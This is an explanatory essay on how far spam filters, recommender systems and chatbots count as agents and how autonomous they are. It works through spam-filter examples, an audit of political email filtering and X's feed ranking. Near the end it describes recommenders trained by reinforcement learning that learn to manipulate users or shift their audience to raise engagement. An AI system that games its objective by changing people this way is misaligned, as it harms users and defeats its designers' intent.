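# Degrees of autonomy in narrow AI systems: how far spam filters, recommender systems and chatbots act as agents

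## What agents and autonomy are

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that senses its environment and acts on it. Autonomy is, roughly, how far the system does this by itself. Under the usual textbook definitions, both terms apply not only to robots but also to fairly simple software that offices and households have run for decades.

A spam filter moves unwanted incoming email out of the inbox. A recommender system picks which videos, articles or products to show a person, usually based on what that person and others chose before. A customer-service chatbot answers customers' questions in ordinary language, and some can also issue a refund or change a booking. All three take in information and act on it. Few people would call a spam filter an agent, but many companies sell chatbots as agents. How far each system is an agent depends on the definition, and the differences between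 definitions matter to anyone deciding what the software may do unattended.

### Sensing and acting

The standard definition of an agent comes from *Intelligent Agents*, the second chapter of Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995. They define an agent as anything one can view as perceiving its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through actuators. A robot's sensors are cameras and range finders, and its actuators are motors. A program receives keystrokes, file contents and network packets, and it acts by displaying something on a screen, writing a file or sending packets.

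A percept is what the agent takes in at one moment, and the percept sequence is everything it has taken in so far. An action is an output that changes something outside the agent, such as moving a message or showing a video. The agent's action at any moment can depend on the whole percept sequence, but not on anything the agent hasn't perceived. A complete list of percept sequences, with the action that follows each, therefore describes the agent's behaviour fully. Russell and Norvig call this mapping the agent function. The agent program is the code that produces the behaviour on some machine.

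Their illustration is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The cleaner perceives which square it is in and whether that square is dirty. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple agent function has it suck if the current square is dirty and otherwise move to the other square. The table begins like this:

| Percept sequence | Action |
|---|---|
| [A, Clean] | Right |
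| [A, Dirty] | Suck |
| [B, Clean] | Left |
| [B, Dirty] | Suck |
| [A, Clean], [A, Clean] | Right |
| [A, Clean], [A, Dirty] | Suck |

The table is infinite unless the length of the percept sequences is limited. There are four possible percepts, so there are 4^t sequences of length t, and a cleaner that runs for T steps needs 4 + 4² + … + 4^T rows. For the lifetime of 1,000 steps that Russell and Norvig use in one example, the table needs more than 10^602 rows. The agent program for the same behaviour needs only three rules: if the square is dirty, suck; otherwise, if in A, go right; otherwise, if in B, go left. Three rules are enough because this cleaner responds only to the current percept and ignores earlier ones, a design that Russell and Norvig call a simple reflex agent.

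The difference between function and program matters in practice because a company that buys a spam filter will often never see its code. The company can still send the filter test messages and record what happens to them. This fills in rows of the table, though only ever a tiny share of them.

The table doesn't show whether the cleaner is any good. Judging that requires a performance measure, a standard for evaluating the states that the environment passes through as the agent acts. If the owner scores the cleaner by how much dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift, its best strategy is to suck up the dirt, dump it on the floor and suck it up again. Awarding one point for each clean square at each time step removes this loophole. Russell and Norvig claim that the three-rule program is then rational, meaning that no other agent has a higher expected score, provided that the cleaner has reliable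 sensors and a floor plan from its designer, and that clean squares stay clean. But if each move loses a point, the same program does badly because it keeps moving between two clean squares until its time runs out. Since the verdict on the same behaviour depends on the standard, an assessor who hasn't stated one has no basis for calling the behaviour good or bad.

Russell and Norvig say that designers should specify an agent's performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors (PEAS) before designing it. In their example of an interactive English tutor, which is fairly closely related to a chatbot, the performance measure is the student's score on a test, and the environment is a set of students and a testing agency. The actuators display exercises, suggestions and corrections, and the sensor is a keyboard.

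Russell and Norvig judge an environment by how complicated the relationship is between the agent's behaviour, its percepts and the performance measure, so an inbox, or a keyboard and a screen, can count as one. Physical surroundings can be simple. A robot that inspects parts on a conveyor belt can rely on constant lighting and familiar parts, and has only two actions, accept and reject. They contrast it with an imaginary program that runs a news website, shows each user the items likely to interest that user, and sells advertising space. This program is in effect a recommender system, and to do well it must learn what users and advertisers want and change its plans when a news source goes down. A spam filter has much in common with the robot, at least until spammers start rewriting their messages to get past it.

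Russell and Norvig describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems, not an absolute characterization" that sorts everything into agents and non-agents. Their definition allows a pocket calculator to be treated as an agent that perceives "2 + 2 =" and chooses the action of displaying "4", but this wouldn't help anyone understand the calculator. They think the agent view is useful where a system has substantial computing resources and its task requires nontrivial decisions, and they leave it to the analyst to judge when that is so.

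### When every program is an agent

Whether a program counts as an agent depends heavily on how the analyst defines "environment", "sensing" and "acting", as Franklin and Graesser (1996) pointed out in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*. If the environment is whatever supplies input and receives output, receiving input counts as sensing, and producing output counts as acting, then every program is an agent, and the word no longer distinguishes one program from another. The boundary between the system and its environment creates the same problem, because an analyst who may draw it anywhere can nearly always find some input and some output crossing it.

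Franklin and Graesser went through ten definitions then in circulation, several of which they tried out on a dull payroll program, and found no general agreement. So they asked what people, most animals, some mobile robots and the software that researchers already called agents have in common, and built their own definition of an "autonomous agent" from the answer. It has five parts:

- The system is "situated within and a part of" some environment. Being an agent is therefore relative to surroundings: a robot whose only sensors are visual stops being one in the dark.
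- It senses that environment and acts on it, without needing anyone else to feed it input or to interpret and use its output.
- It does so "over time", running continually where an ordinary program produces one result and stops.
- It acts "in pursuit of its own agenda". This asks for less than it seems to. The agenda may be a drive that evolution produced or a goal that a programmer designed in.
- Its actions affect what it senses later. In other words there is a feedback loop, a path by which the system's outputs change its later inputs.

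A thermostat counts as an agent under Franklin and Graesser's definition. It has only one or two senses, a single action and a very simple control mechanism, but it runs continuously, and the heat it switches on changes the temperature it measures next. Franklin and Graesser accept this result with some embarrassment ("Strange things sometimes happen at the extremes"). Whether a thermostat would also pass a causal test of agency is a separate question. A payroll program does not meet the definition, because this month's payslips don't normally alter what it reads next month, even if its input and output are loosely counted as sensing and acting. It also lacks continuity, since it runs once and then stops until somebody calls it again.

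Their most useful example is the spell checker. An ordinary one, which the writer runs when the document is finished, is not an agent, for the same reasons as the payroll program. A spell checker that watched the writer type and corrected mistakes on the fly "might well be an agent", they say. Both do the same job and might share a dictionary, so the task alone doesn't determine whether a program is an agent. By the same reasoning, a script that someone runs once to remove junk from an old mailbox is not an agent, but a filter that continuously checks incoming mail might be. It is much harder to say whether such a filter affects its own future percepts than whether a thermostat does.

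Franklin and Graesser concede that the class they have defined is probably too large to be useful. They expect people to narrow it by adding properties such as learning, mobility or the ability to communicate. Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998), in *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, build extra conditions into the definition itself. They require an agent to be capable of flexible action, which means that it responds to changes in good time, takes the initiative where appropriate, and interacts with people or other agents when its task calls for that. By this definition, the thermostat is autonomous but is not an agent. The same is true of xbiff, a small Unix program that watches a user's mail and displays an icon when something new arrives. Yet the article opens by naming personalised email filters among the applications of agents. The boundary apparently falls between a program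 that notices mail and one that sorts it to suit its owner, which makes an ordinary spam filter hard to classify.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Jennings and colleagues called the thermostat autonomous, meaning that it acts without direct intervention by humans or other agents and controls its own actions and internal state. An assessor can most easily observe the first part of this, independence from supervision, which is how much the system does without a person deciding or approving.

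Others, they note, use the word "in a stronger sense", for systems that learn from experience. Russell and Norvig use it this way, and say an agent lacks autonomy to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge instead of its own percepts. Autonomy in this sense also comes in degrees. They recommend starting an agent with some built-in knowledge and the ability to learn, rather than with full autonomy, because an agent with no built-in knowledge and no experience could only act at random. Evolution similarly gives animals reflexes that keep them alive long enough to learn.

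One of their examples shows how much the two meanings differ. The female sphex wasp digs a burrow, stings a caterpillar, drags it to the entrance and goes in to check the burrow before pulling the caterpillar inside. If an entomologist moves the caterpillar a few inches during the check, the wasp drags it back and checks the burrow again, and she will do this dozens of times without changing the routine. She acts without any supervision, but in this part of her life she relies almost entirely on built-in knowledge.

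A spam filter that applies fixed rules and moves messages to a junk folder nobody opens is in the same position as the wasp. A recommender system that proposes stories for a news site's front page can be in the opposite position. Suppose it revises its estimates every night from what readers clicked that day, so that after a year its proposals owe little to the people who wrote it, but an editor must approve each story before it appears. Calling the learning sense of autonomy "stronger" is therefore misleading, because a system can satisfy it and still do nothing without permission.

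The European Union's AI Act distinguishes autonomy from adaptiveness. It defines an AI system partly by its "varying levels of autonomy" and adds that the system may show "adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain autonomy as a degree of independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system's behaviour change while it is in use. A system must have some autonomy to fall under the Act, but it does not have to be adaptive.

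The Commission also requires very little for autonomy. A system qualifies if it generates an output that no person controlled by hand or specified exactly, even if a person typed in all the input. One of the Commission's examples is an expert system, a program that draws conclusions from knowledge that specialists have encoded, which receives its facts from a human and returns a recommendation. Jennings and colleagues considered a nearly identical case, the classic expert system MYCIN, and concluded that it wasn't situated in an environment, because a user supplied the information and the program only gave advice to a third party. Such a program therefore has some autonomy on the Commission's reading, but Jennings and colleagues wouldn't count it as an agent, whether or not it is autonomous. The same disagreement applies to a chatbot that can only talk.

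The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, covers both meanings when it defines autonomy as the degree to which a system can "learn or act without human involvement". The "or" is unfortunate because it groups together systems that need quite different precautions. The unattended fixed filter rates highly because it acts alone, and the front-page recommender because it learns alone. The filter's mistakes can pile up unnoticed, whereas the recommender's behaviour may change after it has been tested. The OECD is more helpful on adaptiveness, giving the example of recommender systems that adjust to individual preferences.

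Machine learning makes it harder to say what counts as built-in knowledge than it was with the wasp. The European Commission describes a spam filter that learns, before release, from emails that people have labelled as spam or not spam, and then classifies new messages by the patterns it found. Suppose that after release it is a frozen model, one whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) no longer change. The filter then can't learn from the new emails it receives, so it is as unable to adapt as the wasp. For a system already in use, whatever it learned before deployment should count as built-in knowledge, even though no programmer wrote it down. The person responsible for the filter needs to know whether it will keep behaving as it did in testing, and for that purpose patterns from last year's training data are as fixed as hand-written rules.

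### What makes a system narrow

Spam filters, recommender systems and chatbots are narrow systems, meaning that each is deployed for a single task or a small set of tasks, whatever else its underlying model could do. A spam filter can do little except sort messages, but the language model inside a customer-service chatbot could usually also write a sonnet or explain photosynthesis. The chatbot is still narrow because of the job the company has given it.

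The Commission distinguishes a system's objectives, which are internal to it, from its intended purpose, which comes from the provider and includes the context of use. For example, a company's virtual assistant may have the objective of answering questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose might be to help one department with certain tasks. Users may then need to keep their questions to that department's field. The instructions for use, the data the assistant draws on and the way the company fits it into its customer-service workflow all help to fulfil the intended purpose. Changing any of these can widen or narrow the assistant's range of tasks without changing the model.

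Knowing that a system is narrow does little to establish whether it is an agent or how autonomous it is. One of the definitions that Franklin and Graesser reviewed required an agent to be "special purpose", but they doubted that this was essential. A narrow task also does not imply close supervision. The spam filter probably has the narrowest task of the three systems, but on most days it runs with no human involvement.

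### The order of an assessment

An assessor of such a system takes these questions in order, because the later answers depend on the earlier ones. The assessor first describes what the system takes in, what it can change, what counts as part of it, and how to judge whether its results are good. For example, an assessor can't tell how much a chatbot does alone without knowing whether it can issue refunds or only talk about them.

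The assessor next grades independence from supervision, which may differ from one action to another. A filter might move messages to the spam folder by itself but need the user's consent to delete them. The assessor then tests whether the system is goal-directed, meaning that it chooses outputs because of their results rather than producing the same outputs whatever follows. Several of the stricter definitions of agency, including some from philosophy, depend partly on this.

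Once the owner knows this, they can set limits, such as a maximum refund. Bounded autonomy is the freedom to act without approval within limits that people have set in advance, and it is presumably what most businesses want from a chatbot that handles money. Supervision comes last because it has to deal with the problems that the limits don't prevent. For example, a spam filter can stay within its limits and still produce a false positive, which is a wanted message treated as spam. Someone then has to find the message and take responsibility for any loss, such as a missed job offer.

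## Describing a spam filter

A spam filter's task is simple enough to illustrate every step in describing a system. The assessor draws the boundary between the system and its environment, then lists percepts and actions, states a performance measure, classifies the environment and checks whether outputs return as inputs. The boundary must come first because the other answers depend on it.

### Where the filter ends

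The narrowest boundary includes only the classifier, the model that receives the features of one message and returns a probability that the message is spam. If the model is frozen, its percept is that one set of features, and its only action is to pass that probability to the mail program, which moves messages to the spam folder.

A wider system boundary also includes the mailbox, with its folders and its "report spam" and "not spam" buttons. Moving a message now counts as an action by the system, and the user's clicks are percepts. The model may still be frozen, but the mailbox can keep a list of senders whose messages the user has moved out of the spam folder. The same newsletter might then go to the spam folder on Monday and to the inbox on Friday, so an assessor can't predict the action from the message alone.

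An even wider boundary includes the retraining process, which collects the messages that users have marked as spam or not spam and computes new parameters from them. After an update, the filter may treat a kind of message differently even for someone who has never marked a message.

| What the boundary encloses | Percepts | Actions | What can change its behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Features of one message | Passing a spam probability to the mail program | Nothing, while the model is frozen |
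| Classifier and mailbox | Incoming messages, one user's clicks | Moving messages between folders | That user's clicks, through stored lists |
| Classifier, mailbox and retraining | Messages and clicks from many users | Moving messages for all of them | Clicks and messages, through new parameters |

Whether the filter is autonomous in the learning sense depends on whether retraining counts as part of the filter. If it does, an update is the filter learning from its own percepts. Otherwise, an update is a change that an outside party makes to the filter. Both descriptions are legitimate, but a vendor who advertises a filter that keeps learning, and then offers last year's test results as evidence of how it behaves, is using the first description for the advertisement and the second for the test results.

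Engineers may check each new model before release. The assessor should place these engineers outside the system's boundary, because it makes little sense to ask how much the system does without people if the people are part of it.

### A naive Bayes filter by hand

Naive Bayes is an early method of spam filtering that a person can work through with pencil and paper. It starts from a prior, the probability that a message is spam before anyone looks at its contents. For each word it also needs two likelihoods: how often the word occurs in spam, and how often in wanted mail. The filter gets these by counting words in messages that people have already sorted. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior, the probability of spam in the light of the words:

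P(spam | words) = P(spam) × P(words | spam) / [P(spam) × P(words | spam) + P(wanted) × P(words | wanted)]

The method is naive because it treats words as independent of one another within spam and within wanted mail. P(words | spam) is then the product of the likelihoods of the individual words.

Suppose a message contains "free", "prize" and "meeting". The likelihoods below and the prior of 0.6 are illustrative, though Google once said that 50–70% of Gmail's incoming mail was spam, a range that includes this prior, according to ITPro's *Google claims to block 99.9% of phishing attacks using machine learning*. To keep the calculation short, the example ignores words that are absent from the message.

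| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of wanted mail containing it |
|---|---|---|
| free | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| prize | 0.10 | 0.002 |
| meeting | 0.02 | 0.10 |

For spam, the product is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.00036. For wanted mail, it is 0.4 × 0.03 × 0.002 × 0.10 = 0.0000024. The posterior probability of spam is therefore 0.00036 / 0.0003624, or about 0.993. The odds started at 1.5 to 1 in favour of spam. "Free" multiplied them by 10, "prize" multiplied them by 50 and "meeting" divided them by 5, giving final odds of 150 to 1.

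To act on a probability, the filter also needs a threshold, and choosing one is part of setting limits on the system. In *A Bayesian Approach to Filtering Junk E-Mail*, Sahami, Dumais and colleagues (1998) classified a message as junk only if its probability of being junk was above 99.9%. That threshold leaves the example message in the inbox. In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) set his at 90%, which sends the message to the spam folder. Two filters can therefore receive the same percepts and calculate the same probabilities but have different agent functions because their thresholds differ.

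Besides single words, the percepts of the filter that Sahami and colleagues built included about 35 phrases, such as "only $", and about 20 other features, including the type of domain the sender used, whether the message had an attachment, and when it arrived, since most junk came at night. In a test on 251 messages, adding the 20 non-phrase features to the words and phrases raised the share of junk caught from 94.3% to 98.3%, and the share of legitimate mail let through from 94.7% to 100%. An assessor who records only that the filter "reads the text" would miss the percepts that helped most.

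They also doubted that naive Bayes gives accurate probabilities, because its independence assumption is false. "Free" and "prize" presumably appear together in a lot of spam, so counting them as independent evidence overstates the evidence for spam. The 0.993 above is better read as a score than as an estimate that 993 in 1,000 such messages are spam.

Graham trained his filter on his own mail, about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 others. The word "Lisp", the name of a programming language, appeared often in his ordinary mail and never in his spam, so it worked as "a kind of password" for reaching him. He proposed giving every user two delete buttons, one for spam and one for other mail, and adding each deleted message to the matching half of that user's training data. This makes retraining part of the system and gives every user a different filter.

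Google also says that Gmail relies on "machine learning powered by user feedback" to catch spam. According to Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday*, from December 2024, a new language model trained on phishing, malware and spam blocks 20% more spam than before and reviews 1,000 times more user-reported spam each day. Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*, an undated page that was online in August 2026, states that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware. These are the company's own figures. They justify listing user reports among the percepts, but the blocking rate doesn't measure how much wanted mail the filter misfiles.

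### Judging the results

A missed spam message usually wastes a second or two of its reader's time, while a false positive can make the reader miss an appointment or lose a contract. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) included this difference in a performance measure in *Adversarial Classification*. They gave a filter one point for each message it classified correctly and deducted one for each spam message it missed. For each false positive, they tried penalties of 10, 100 and 1,000 points.

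Whether a filter is worth having depends on the size of the penalty. In a test close to real use, Sahami and colleagues trained a filter on 2,593 messages that one user had received over a year, then ran it on all 222 messages that arrived the following week. The filter caught 36 of the 45 junk messages and misfiled 3 of the 177 legitimate ones. Under this scoring, with a penalty of 10, it gets 210 − 9 − 30 = 171 points. Having no filter would score 177 − 45 = 132, so the filter is worth having. With a penalty of 100, the filter scores −99, and the user would do better to delete the junk by hand. The two options score the same at a penalty of 23.

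Sahami and colleagues considered the filter practical for commercial use because the user had lost nothing important in the three misfiled messages. One was a piece of junk mail that somebody had forwarded with the words "Check out this spam...", and the other two were news stories about hype among search engines. This is a reasonable way to judge a filter, but it replaces a count of errors with an estimate of their importance, and they made the estimate after seeing which errors had occurred. Three misfiled messages in another week might have included a bill. An assessor should decide how to weigh errors before looking at them, and should test on more than one person's mail.

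For this test, Sahami and colleagues used all the mail that arrived during the week, a practice worth copying. The earlier collections came from users who had already deleted much of their legitimate mail, so they left out messages that people want to read once and then delete.

### The inbox as an environment

In *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig classify environments by a few properties that largely determine what kind of program can handle them. One system they rate is a robot that picks parts off a conveyor belt and puts them in bins, which is similar to the inspection robot that can only accept or reject items. The table shows their ratings beside those a spam filter seems to deserve.

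| Property | Part-picking robot | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Do the sensors detect everything relevant to the choice? | Partially | Partially: the message doesn't show whether the user wants it |
| Is the system the only agent? | Yes | No: spammers write to get past it |
| Do the current state and the action fix what happens next? | No (stochastic) | No (stochastic) |
| Is each decision separate from earlier ones? | Yes (episodic) | Yes with a frozen model, no with retraining |
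| Does the environment wait while the system decides? | No (dynamic) | Yes, near enough: the message doesn't change |
| Are states, percepts and actions discrete? | No (continuous) | Yes: characters and folders |

The filter has the easier job in the last two rows. It never has to judge the angle of a joint, and it can hold a message while it decides. ITPro reported that Gmail was holding back fewer than 0.05% of messages for a closer phishing check, so delay belongs on the list of actions for such a filter.

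The spam filter differs from the robot in the row about other agents. Russell and Norvig count something else in the environment as an agent if it is best described as maximising a performance measure that depends on what the system does. A defective part has no stake in the inspection, but a spammer earns money only if the filter lets the message through, so the spammer counts as an agent and the environment is competitive.

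Spammers also make it less clear that a filter's decisions are separate from one another. Russell and Norvig call spotting defective parts episodic because the robot's decision about one part doesn't affect whether the next part is defective. They add that if a large batch of defective parts comes along, the robot should learn from several observations that the distribution has changed. A spam campaign resembles such a batch, except that its wording often depends on what filters stopped the month before.

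They treat one further property, whether the environment is known, as a fact about the agent's or designer's knowledge. A spam filter's environment is only partly known. The designer knows exactly what happens when the filter moves a message to a folder, but not how the sender will respond.

### Senders who adapt

The example message had odds of 150 to 1 in favour of spam. Suppose the spammer adds the word "agenda", which occurs in 0.5% of spam and 5% of wanted mail (again, illustrative figures). The odds fall to 15 to 1 and the probability of spam to 0.94. A second word with the same likelihoods lowers the probability to 0.6, well below Graham's threshold, so the filter lets the message through even though it still mentions the free prize.

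Graham had seen this happen by accident. One advertisement got through his filter because it mentioned several programming languages and a friend's name, Morris. He thought spammers would find it hard to do on purpose, since each user's filter would have learned a different vocabulary and a spam message would have to look like that user's ordinary mail.

Dalvi and colleagues tested a much better-informed spammer. They described filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary who can alter spam but not wanted mail. The adversary gains value when a spam message gets through and loses value with each alteration. It looks for the set of changes that gets the message past the filter with the smallest loss, and makes them if the loss is less than the gain. In the simplest version, each success was worth 20 and each added word subtracted 1, so the spammer could add about 20 words.

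The test used 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. With the lowest penalty for false positives, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the spam messages before the adversary changed anything. The filter missed all 481 when the adversary could add words, and 408 when the adversary could only replace words with synonyms.

Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for the adversary's changes. For each incoming message, it identifies the spam messages that the adversary would have changed into that one, and counts their probabilities as evidence that the message is spam. This filter missed 93 spam messages when the adversary added words and 164 when it used synonyms. Against added words, it produced no false positives, compared with two for the ordinary filter. A sensible adversary rarely sends spam unaltered, so a message that looks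 like undisguised spam is more likely to be legitimate.

These results assume that each player knows the other's costs and methods in full, which Dalvi and colleagues admit is unlikely in practice. A real spammer has to discover the innocent-looking words by trial and error, and a real filter has to estimate the spammer's budget. I therefore take the fall from 387 caught messages to none as evidence of how fragile an unprepared filter can be, rather than as a forecast.

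They also let the game continue for many rounds, with both sides adjusting, but it never settled. The adversary padded its spam with innocent-looking words until retraining made those words look suspicious. It then switched to other words, which let the old ones look innocent again, and the filter's score alternated between two values. Dalvi and colleagues argue that ordinary methods for coping with changing data don't solve this problem, because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier.

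Franklin and Graesser require that an agent's actions affect what it senses later. A spam filter can affect its later input. When it diverts a campaign, fewer people respond, the spammer rewrites the message, and the filter receives different mail. But this effect depends on other people's decisions and on how many mailboxes the filter protects. Spammers can hardly ignore Gmail's filter, but they are unlikely to notice one that protects a single family's mail. The same code could therefore meet the condition at a large provider and fail it on a home server. This is awkward, but Franklin and Graesser did say that a system is an agent only relative to some environment.

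The filter also influences its own training by a shorter path, through the corrections users make. Users can report missed spam when they see it in the inbox, but they seldom open the spam folder, so most false positives never get a "not spam" click, and the next model is trained without those corrections. Graham noticed that this gets worse as filters improve, because users then have less reason to check what the filter has caught. An assessor who treats the classifier alone as the system will miss this feedback loop, since clicks aren't among the classifier's percepts.

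Franklin and Graesser's definition may require more than a causal path from a system's actions to its later percepts. Their agent acts "so as to" affect those percepts, as a thermostat switches on the heat so that the temperature will rise. A spam filter can provoke spammers into disguising their messages better, but this does not help the filter. A large provider's filter meets the condition if the phrase requires only an effect, but an ordinary classifier probably does not if the system must choose its actions because of that effect. Deciding whether it does takes a separate test.

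### Auditing a filter from outside

Outsiders who want to know how a commercial filter behaves have to collect mail and record where it goes. Iqbal, Khan and colleagues did this during the 2020 US election for *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022). They opened 102 new accounts, 34 each at Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, and signed them up for mail from 2 presidential, 78 Senate and 156 House candidates. Between July and November the accounts received 318,108 messages. The researchers left 66 accounts untouched as a baseline and divided the other 36 into three groups. They read all the mail in one group, moved everything from the inbox to spam in another, and moved everything from spam to the inbox in the third.

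In the untouched accounts, Gmail sent 67.6% of Republican candidates' mail to spam and 8.2% of Democratic candidates' mail. Outlook sent 75.4% of the Republicans' mail to spam and 95.8% of the Democrats'. Yahoo also sent a larger share of the Democrats' mail to spam, by 14.2 percentage points. Each service was fairly consistent across its 22 untouched accounts, and the account holder's supposed age, sex and ethnicity made no difference.

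The two parties write different emails, so a gap might reflect style or subject rather than affiliation. Iqbal and colleagues therefore paired similar messages from the two parties, first by properties such as length, capital letters and number of links, then separately by the vocabulary of various campaign topics. Gmail's gap shrank for some topics, partly because Gmail had sent almost all Republican emails with terms such as "radical left" to spam, and there were few similar Democratic emails to pair them with. The gap was still above 40 points in every comparison.

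Matching can only account for differences that the researchers could observe. They couldn't see how many other recipients had reported each campaign as spam, and they say the filters may have learned from voters who did so. They had no reason to think that any provider had set out to influence the election. Their percentages also describe inboxes that few voters have, since the accounts were new, subscribed to 236 campaigns and, in the baseline group, never opened a message.

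The treated accounts give the best evidence of where to draw the boundary. After the researchers had completed five rounds of moving mail from spam to the inbox, Gmail sent only 5.34% of Republican mail and no Democratic mail to spam in those accounts. The same treatment made little difference at Outlook and Yahoo, and reading the mail without moving it had a negligible effect at all three services. An assessor of Gmail should therefore count moves between folders as percepts. The untreated Gmail accounts didn't improve in the same way, so much of the change must have been specific to the account. The audit can't show whether Gmail used a list of trusted senders or adjusted a model.

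Google replied that there were misperceptions about how Gmail's filter works, and that the academics had since clarified their findings. Its explanation that filtering relies on user feedback is consistent with the possibility that Iqbal and colleagues raised, but doesn't settle whether the filter was making mistakes. In 2015 Google had put Gmail's false positive rate at 0.05%, according to TechRadar's *Google is building the ultimate spam-killing AI*, but that is an average, and the rate for one small category of mail could still be very high.

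Whether campaign mail in the spam folder is a false positive depends on whose wishes the performance measure refers to. The test accounts had asked for the mail, so by the account holders' wishes every diverted message was an error. If the measure is what most recipients of that campaign want, and many of them had reported it as spam, the filter may have classified it correctly. It may also have been acting on complaints from a hostile minority. To tell these cases apart, an auditor would need to know how many complaints each campaign received and have some idea of who made them, which the contents of 102 mailboxes can't show.

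## Describing a recommender system that changes its users

A recommender system can change what people want, because their interests depend partly on what they have already watched or read. Those interests affect what they click next, and the system learns from the clicks. A spam filter, by contrast, can misfile a newsletter without changing whether the account holder wants to read it. The assessor needs to describe how a recommender learns as well as how it ranks, because two recommenders can rank by the same formula but differ in whether their training rewards changing users.

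### How a feed ranks posts

The social network X released the code for its For You feed in January 2026, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised an update every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X’s algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. In an overview that accompanied the May version, X (2026) described what happens when someone opens the feed:

1. The system fetches the user's recent activity, such as likes, replies and shares, and the list of accounts the user follows.
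2. It collects candidate posts. Some are recent posts from followed accounts. To find others, a retrieval model represents the user and every post as lists of numbers and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.
3. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts with authors or keywords that the user has blocked or muted.
4. A transformer, the kind of neural network inside most chatbots, estimates the probability of 15 responses to each post. These include liking it, replying, lingering over it, following its author and reporting it.
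5. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.
6. It lowers the scores of authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and sorts the posts by score.
7. The top posts go to the user after a last check for spam, violence and deleted posts.

The weights can matter as much as the predictions. Suppose a like has a weight of 1, a reply has a weight of 5, and reports are the only other response that counts (all numbers are illustrative).

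| | P(like) | P(reply) | P(report) | Score if a report weighs −50 | Score if a report weighs −100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Political insult | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Switching from one weight to the other changes whether the insult or the photo comes first, although the model's predictions stay the same. The weights are therefore similar to a spam filter's threshold, and the company can adjust them without changing the model.

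X's overview shows which weights are positive and which are negative, but not how large they are. Twitter, as X was then called, published an earlier algorithm in 2023. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, that algorithm gave negative feedback a high weight, but platforms change their weights often. An auditor who has the code but not the current weights can't tell whether the photo or the insult would come first. The German media research institute Leibniz-HBI similarly doubted, in *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, that releasing part of the code would bring clarity.

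The system records how the user responds to the ranked list and includes those responses in the activity it fetches next time. Someone who watches two videos of street fights may get more of them on the next visit, even from a frozen model, because the model's input has changed. Retraining on the logged responses of many users adds a slower feedback loop. X's overview doesn't cover retraining, so an assessor would have to ask how often it happens and which responses it uses. The log also contains reactions only to posts that the system showed, a gap like the one that arises when users don't open their spam folders.

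People who make content also respond to the feed. *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) argues that standard recommender designs don't account for these responses. One of its examples is the two-tower model, which learns one set of numbers for viewers and another for content, and implicitly treats viewers' preferences and the available content as fixed. X's retrieval model uses this design. Retraining can update the model as people change, but the design doesn't represent the recommender as a cause of the change.

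### Predicting, exploring and planning ahead

A simple recommender predicts a user's next response to each item and ranks the items by that prediction. Suppose 30 of 100 viewers clicked on cooking videos, and 1 of 4 clicked on chess videos. A system that ranks by these rates will show cooking and may never show chess often enough to reveal that it would have done better.

A bandit is a learning algorithm that deals with this problem by sometimes showing an option to learn more about it. In the example, it would try chess on more viewers and switch to it if 40% of them clicked. Bandits don't usually plan, though. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) points out that bandit algorithms typically assume that each case comes from the same unchanging distribution. Under that assumption, showing chess today gives the system information about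 viewers without changing them.

Reinforcement learning does not make this assumption. The system learns by trial and error to maximise a sum of present and future rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ might be the present click and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. If γ is 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the system is called myopic.

Dean and colleagues give a small model of boredom that helps show what a longer horizon adds. A user's watch time is the quality of the video multiplied by the user's attention span. After each video, the attention span becomes half its old value plus the quality of that video. If every video has a quality of 1, attention span and watch time both stay at 2. A single video with a quality of 0.5 immediately reduces watch time by 1. It also reduces the attention span to 1.5, so the next good video gets a watch time of 1.5, the one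 after that 1.75, and so on. These later losses add up to another 1. A myopic system counts only the immediate loss, which is half the total.

In this example, planning ahead also benefits the user, because the system learns not to bore people. But planning ahead also favours any change in users that raises later engagement, whether or not they would welcome it. In *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis with simulated users, Sparr (2022) warns that such a system can learn to influence people if that brings more clicks. Restricting how far ahead the system plans may limit this.

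X's published formula adds up predicted responses to the post itself, so in form it belongs with the simple predictors. But some of those responses may be proxies for later effects. A user who follows an author today will see that author's posts for months, so a large weight on following would favour posts that change what users see later.

### Auto-induced distributional shift

A recommender that predicts clicks can become more accurate by getting better at predicting its current users or by acquiring users who are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues coined the term auto-induced distributional shift for a change in an algorithm's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The change may affect who uses the service, as when an inflammatory feed drives moderate readers away. It may also affect what the remaining users want, since seeing a false story can make similar stories more believable.

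Such shifts aren't always bad. A working collision alarm makes drivers brake, which prevents the crashes it predicts. But in news recommendation, Krueger and colleagues consider gains from changing the audience a form of cheating, because the designers wanted better predictions about the existing audience.

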